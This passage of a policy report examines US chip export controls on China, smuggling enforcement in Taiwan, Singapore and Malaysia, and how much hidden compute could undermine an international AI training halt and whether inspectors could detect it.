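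Domestic politics currently favours tighter controls. The November rule followed the scandal over Huang, heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, and reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. On 23 November Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The same day Nvidia reinstated Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, after Trump intervened (AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026)). Trump owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The White House says that outside institutions manage the stock and that he can't direct them.

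Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Analysts quoted in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect Congress to push for tighter rules while the White House tries to keep relations with Beijing steady. Many Republicans also want tighter rules. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

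Congress could make the controls more durable by writing them into law, because the executive branch could not repeal a law by itself. It made all eight decisions in the table without a vote in Congress. But the Chip Security Act would protect only chip tracking in this way, and the president would remain free to decide which chips China may buy.

### Does selling keep China dependent?

Huang makes two arguments for selling to China. The first is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for CUDA and so remain dependent on an American company, while those who can't get the chips help Huawei improve. The second is that sales to China pay for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

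The point about Huawei has merit, but the argument assumes that Chinese companies are free to buy whatever they prefer. Beijing rationed the H200 and discouraged purchases of the H20, so American sellers can't make China more dependent on their chips than its government allows. Beijing can let in enough chips to relieve the worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

The argument about research money is even weaker. The 80,000 or so H200s that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter equal 1–2% of the compute it produces in an average quarter of 2026. Customers elsewhere are also short of chips, so Nvidia could probably have used much of the same factory capacity to make chips for them.

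The main argument against selling chips is that Chinese laboratories say compute is what they lack most, and a chip sold lawfully is as useful to them as a smuggled one. Supporters of sales can reply that lasting influence over China's industry is worth giving it a few years of extra compute. That reply would be more persuasive if Washington had kept to one policy. Each cut-off gives Chinese companies another reason to look for a supplier that Washington can't control, and they can use the chips they get after each reversal while they look. When Huang returned, the state-backed Global Times warned readers not to expect looser restrictions and called again for self-reliance.

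### Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

The United States claims jurisdiction over Nvidia chips anywhere, but its officials can't search a warehouse in Taipei or arrest its owner. They need the local authorities, who enforce local law. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported in June that Taiwan does not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Taiwan has no equivalent of the American ban on these goods, so prosecutors who want to punish a smuggler have to find another offence, such as falsifying documents.

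This is slowly changing. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its export control list, which would make illicit shipments to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, but he gave no starting date, according to Taiwan's *Liberty Times*. Offenders would face up to five years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The change is part of a trade agreement with Washington, under which Taiwan plans to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Pressure on a friendly trading partner seems to have worked here, much as the research on sanctions would predict. However, an ally that tightens its law to get lower tariffs has less reason to enforce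 it if the tariffs return.

Singapore's government said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it would not let companies use deception to evade them. Its prosecutors therefore charged the three men in the $390 million server case with fraud, for allegedly misleading the suppliers about who would use the servers. This approach works against buyers who lie to their suppliers, but it wouldn't catch a supplier and a buyer who worked together to evade the controls, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

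Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips from the country to get a permit and notify the government 30 days ahead. The rule gives customs officers legal grounds to stop a shipment, but they still have to find it among everything else that passes through Malaysian ports. Malaysia also has mixed incentives to enforce the rule, since Chinese companies provide much of the business for its new data centres.

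### If China became an enforcer

The incentives would be very different if the United States and China agreed to limit AI computing together. Chinese law currently allows people to sell smuggled chips openly. Under an agreement, an unregistered chip would violate China's own commitments, and Chinese police could raid the sellers. Beijing has shown that it can control what its largest companies buy, since they mostly complied when it blocked the H20 and rationed the H200.

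Smuggling would also become less profitable. If fear of Chinese inspectors put off enough buyers to cut the black-market markup from 50% to 20%, and the penalty equaled the chips' value, officials would need to seize only 9% of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable, instead of 20%. If they caught smugglers only after delivery, they would need to catch one in five instead of one in two. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is already detected. The markup might fall less, because sellers would want more for the extra risk, but there would be fewer sales either way.

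An agreement with China would also ease several of the pressures that undo controls today. China would have no reason to withhold rare earths over limits it had accepted, and Taiwan could enforce those limits without angering Beijing. When the United States unilaterally reverses a control now, it gains revenue or a trade concession. Under an agreement, a reversal would release China from its own obligations, so the United States would have more to lose.

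But an agreement would create its own problems. The Chinese or American government could reliably enforce it against private companies and still run a secret project itself. American companies that now lobby to sell more chips to China would probably lobby against a worldwide limit on sales. China would also be reluctant to accept a limit that locked in its present compute disadvantage of about seven to one. It might demand more chips as a condition of signing, and it would keep them if the agreement later collapsed.

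### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Around the time of their September summit in Washington, U.S. and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI since Trump returned to office, though he was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

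In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but they did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

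None of this restricts compute. The two governments have published no limits on training runs or chip numbers, and no arrangements for inspection or penalties. The Shenzhen talks also did not settle the dispute over the existing controls. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

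Before the September summit, *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) predicted little agreement on AI, and so far that has been mostly right. China shows some signs of movement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that the industry there is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), so the chip controls could be under negotiation again within weeks.

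## How much hidden compute would defeat a halt, and could it be found?

About 80 H100s running for a year could break the strictest halt yet drafted in detail, and no known method would reliably find them. Looser proposals could tolerate up to about 80,000 H100s running for a year, and a site of that size would be hard to hide. But the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so a limit that inspectors can enforce at first may be unenforceable a few years later.

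### The draft agreement

The strictest proposal is the full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a Californian research group, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. The United States and China would jointly lead and police the agreement.

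The draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of existing models, many of which are free to download and impossible to recall.

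Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Members would therefore have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and register the type, number and location of its chips. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together or are in servers linked at more than 25 gigabits per second. The draft also caps an undeclared cluster's memory at that of 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

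At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Nuclear verification works in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that governments declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations by measurement and surveillance. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

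The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody can predict which capabilities will appear at which scale, and to leave a margin for better training methods. A secret run slightly above the limit would break the agreement but would probably produce a model no better than existing ones. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous run would need, but it might be ten or a thousand times the limit.

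### How many chips a forbidden run needs

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP:

- One H100: 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 28,900 days
- 16 H100s: about 1,810 days, or five years
- 1,000 H100s: about 29 days

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need only two years. They assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and reach 50% of peak speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The assumptions matter little for a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would finish in 12 days instead of 29.

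A forbidden training run on a permitted cluster would take two to five years, which is long enough to discourage most people from attempting it. The limit on further training of existing models is much easier to break, because the same legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in two and a half to six months. This looks like the weakest point in the draft's numbers, particularly as the best downloadable models improve.

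Other proposals would allow much larger runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two that would ban it above 10²⁷. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would reach each limit in a year, how much power they would draw at about one kilowatt each, and their share of the roughly 20 million in the world at the end of 2025.

| Training limit | H100-equivalents needed for a one-year run | Power | Share of world compute |
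|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 0.08 MW | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 0.8 MW | 0.004% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 8 MW | 0.04% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 79 MW | 0.4% |

Smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If those chips all worked together for 100 days, they could perform:

660,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is more than 2,000 times the limit in the draft agreement and about twice the loosest limit in the table. The chips have many owners, and putting them all in one place would require a site more than half the size of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. But a thousand of the chips, or 0.15% of the total, would be enough for a violator to pass the 10²⁴ limit every month.

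### Why a halt can't tolerate a 3% leak

The smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world's compute. Suppose export controls are meant to keep ten million H100-equivalents from a rival that has three million, and 3% of the ten million get through. The rival gains 300,000, or 10% more than it had. Officials could reasonably call these controls a success, because frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and a 10% gain moves the rival forward by about 25 days (4^0.069 ≈ 1.1, and 0.069 of a year is 25 days).

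Under a halt, the same 300,000 H100-equivalents could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half hours. If 300 owners had 1,000 each, each owner could reach that total in a month. Catching 299 of them would not be enough if the last one trained a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues argue, correctly in the case of a halt, that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only from their share of the total. A million hidden H100-equivalents would be 5% of the world's compute today and 1% if the total grew to 100 million H100-equivalents, but they could train the same models in both cases. A halt therefore could not ignore existing chips, even though some people argue that it could because new chips will soon outnumber them.

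A higher compute limit lets a halt work even if more chips stay hidden. With a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, an owner of 1,000 H100s would need 79 years for a forbidden run, so governments could miss hundreds of such owners as long as they didn't combine their chips. But a higher limit would also let developers lawfully train much more capable models. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP turned out to be dangerous, even perfect enforcement of the limit would not prevent their training.

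### Better methods shrink the problem run

Researchers call the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability algorithmic progress, and they disagree widely about how fast it is.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given AI capability each year. The draft agreement uses a threefold annual reduction, based on a 2024 study of language models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the reduction is severalfold and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure, which would mean that the compute needed halves every two months.

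These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figure tracks which model used the least compute to reach each level on a capabilities index, and the average depends on how the author chose to weight the levels. It describes how quickly developers can catch up with existing models. They can also use distillation to catch up, which would not help a secret project surpass every existing model. Sixty times a year is therefore probably too high for the training run that a halt most needs to prevent, while three times looks like the low end of recent estimates.

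Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, which would take 79,000 H100-equivalents one year to perform. The table shows how soon a one-year run could train such a model on 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, and on 16, the number the draft would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fits on 10,000 | Fits on 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 years | 7.7 years |
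| 10 times | 11 months | 3.7 years |
| 60 times | 6 months | 2.1 years |

Governments can respond by lowering the limit each year, but then they must find smaller and smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of progress at the slowest rate in the table.

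The estimates may overstate what a small hidden cluster could gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more in larger runs. If future improvements are similar, a developer limited to small runs will benefit less than average, and the actual times will be longer than those in the last column.

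A halt could also slow the progress itself. Scher and colleagues would outlaw research that advances frontier AI, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They argue that without a ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to 10% would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 12% and lengthen the 1.9 years in the table to 19. This calculation is very rough, and it could be far too optimistic if AI systems can do research by themselves.

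A research ban would be hard to verify by monitoring chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The draft agreement would allow twice that many unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research group would eventually want more compute than it could easily hide.

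### Twenty million what?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than chips. They come from Epoch AI, which estimates that Google has the computing power of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The world total is therefore about 20 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure of 1.12 million is consistent with this, since it is 5.5% of 20.2 million and Epoch AI estimates China's share at just over 5%.

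Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents and leave about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors might then have to find a million H100s, or only 400,000 Blackwells, since each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

Smuggling makes the ownership figures less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not count smuggled chips as Chinese, but their makers sold them to someone, so many are probably among the 3.36 million chips listed under other owners. If all 660,000 smuggled chips were in that group, about a fifth of it would actually be in China.

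Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Using public sources and looking only for large sites, Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15% of the total, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Governments could certainly do better, for example by requiring their own companies to report their chips and checking the reports against sales records. Finding chips is harder when a government is hiding them itself.

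The totals are also a year old. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. At that pace, the world will have more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the same share is untraceable, the untraceable amount will have grown from 1 million to 2.6 million.

### What inspectors can see from outside

A large data centre is easy to spot because it must shed a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The computers at a 10-megawatt site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

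The table combines their account of each size of site with Scher and colleagues' views on how easy such a site would be to find.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Scher and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Unclear |
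| 100 or fewer | 0.1 MW or less | Ordinary air conditioning | May be quite difficult |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a computer program classified satellite images of buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and the study did not test sites that someone had tried to hide. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

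Electricity records have a similar limit. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much. Inspectors would also need the local power company's help, whereas satellite images can be collected without anyone's permission.

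Satellites could help enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, since a violator in a hurry would need tens of thousands of chips, but they would be almost useless for a ban at 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit is lowered, detection will fail before the other two parts of enforcement. Inspectors at a declared site can watch each chip however low the limit is, and new chips will come from a handful of factories for years.

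If governments could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. The hidden stock would then shrink, because AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI. But algorithms improve faster than chips wear out. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall 243-fold in five years, so a few surviving chips could do what the whole stock could do at the start.

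### Following chips and people

Most researchers who study verification would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this partly because one training run may span several sites. A violator with 20,000 chips could split them among four sites of 5,000, each below the size that satellites reliably detect. Smaller sites also attract less press attention. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together hold significant compute.

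Chip tracking works much better for new chips than for old ones. Most existing chips were not built to prove their location to inspectors, and an unregistered chip will never receive a location check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use features inside the chips or devices attached to them, and most of these still need years of development. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, which governments could use almost immediately. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

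Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they do not claim that their methods would find 80 chips. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already well over the draft agreement's limit.

Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because its only physically noticeable inputs are chips and data centres, and a project needs relatively few of them. However, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier. Governments could interview them, offer rewards, and promise asylum to informants and their families. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

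Inspectors would also need the right to follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so. Under the draft agreement, such inspections need the approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. That seems to let either government block a search of its own territory, which would leave the other to rely on its spies.

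### How long secret nuclear sites stayed hidden

Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea all built undeclared nuclear sites. The dates below are approximate because the start of construction is often uncertain and intelligence agencies sometimes knew about a site before the public did.

| Site | Work began | Came to light | Time hidden | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
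| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence |
| Syria's al-Kibar reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs |
| North Korea's Yongbyon enrichment plant | 2009 | 2010 | 1½ years | North Korea showed it to visiting Americans |

Every one of these sites stayed hidden for longer than a small cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do it in a month, and 80 could do it within a year. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would be harder to evade, because even a violator who stayed hidden for two years, as Iran did at Natanz, would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents to reach that threshold. A site of that size draws four times the minimum power at which satellites could find it.

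The real record is probably worse than the table shows, because the table includes only sites that were found. North Korea equipped the Yongbyon plant so quickly that many experts suspect it had already built another one elsewhere. A view from outside can also reveal little about a site. Allied aircraft bombed one of Iraq's main enrichment sites in 1991 without knowing what it was for.

Human sources helped expose several of these sites. The National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to find a secret store of nuclear weapons or material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. During the Second World War, informants gave the Soviet Union the outlines of the Manhattan Project and many of its technical details, although the United States kept some other large programmes secret.

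A secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would probably leak too. But a nuclear programme needs mines, factories and thousands of workers, while a few people could run a cluster of 80 chips. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The smallest clusters are therefore the least likely to have an informant, and they are also the hardest to see.
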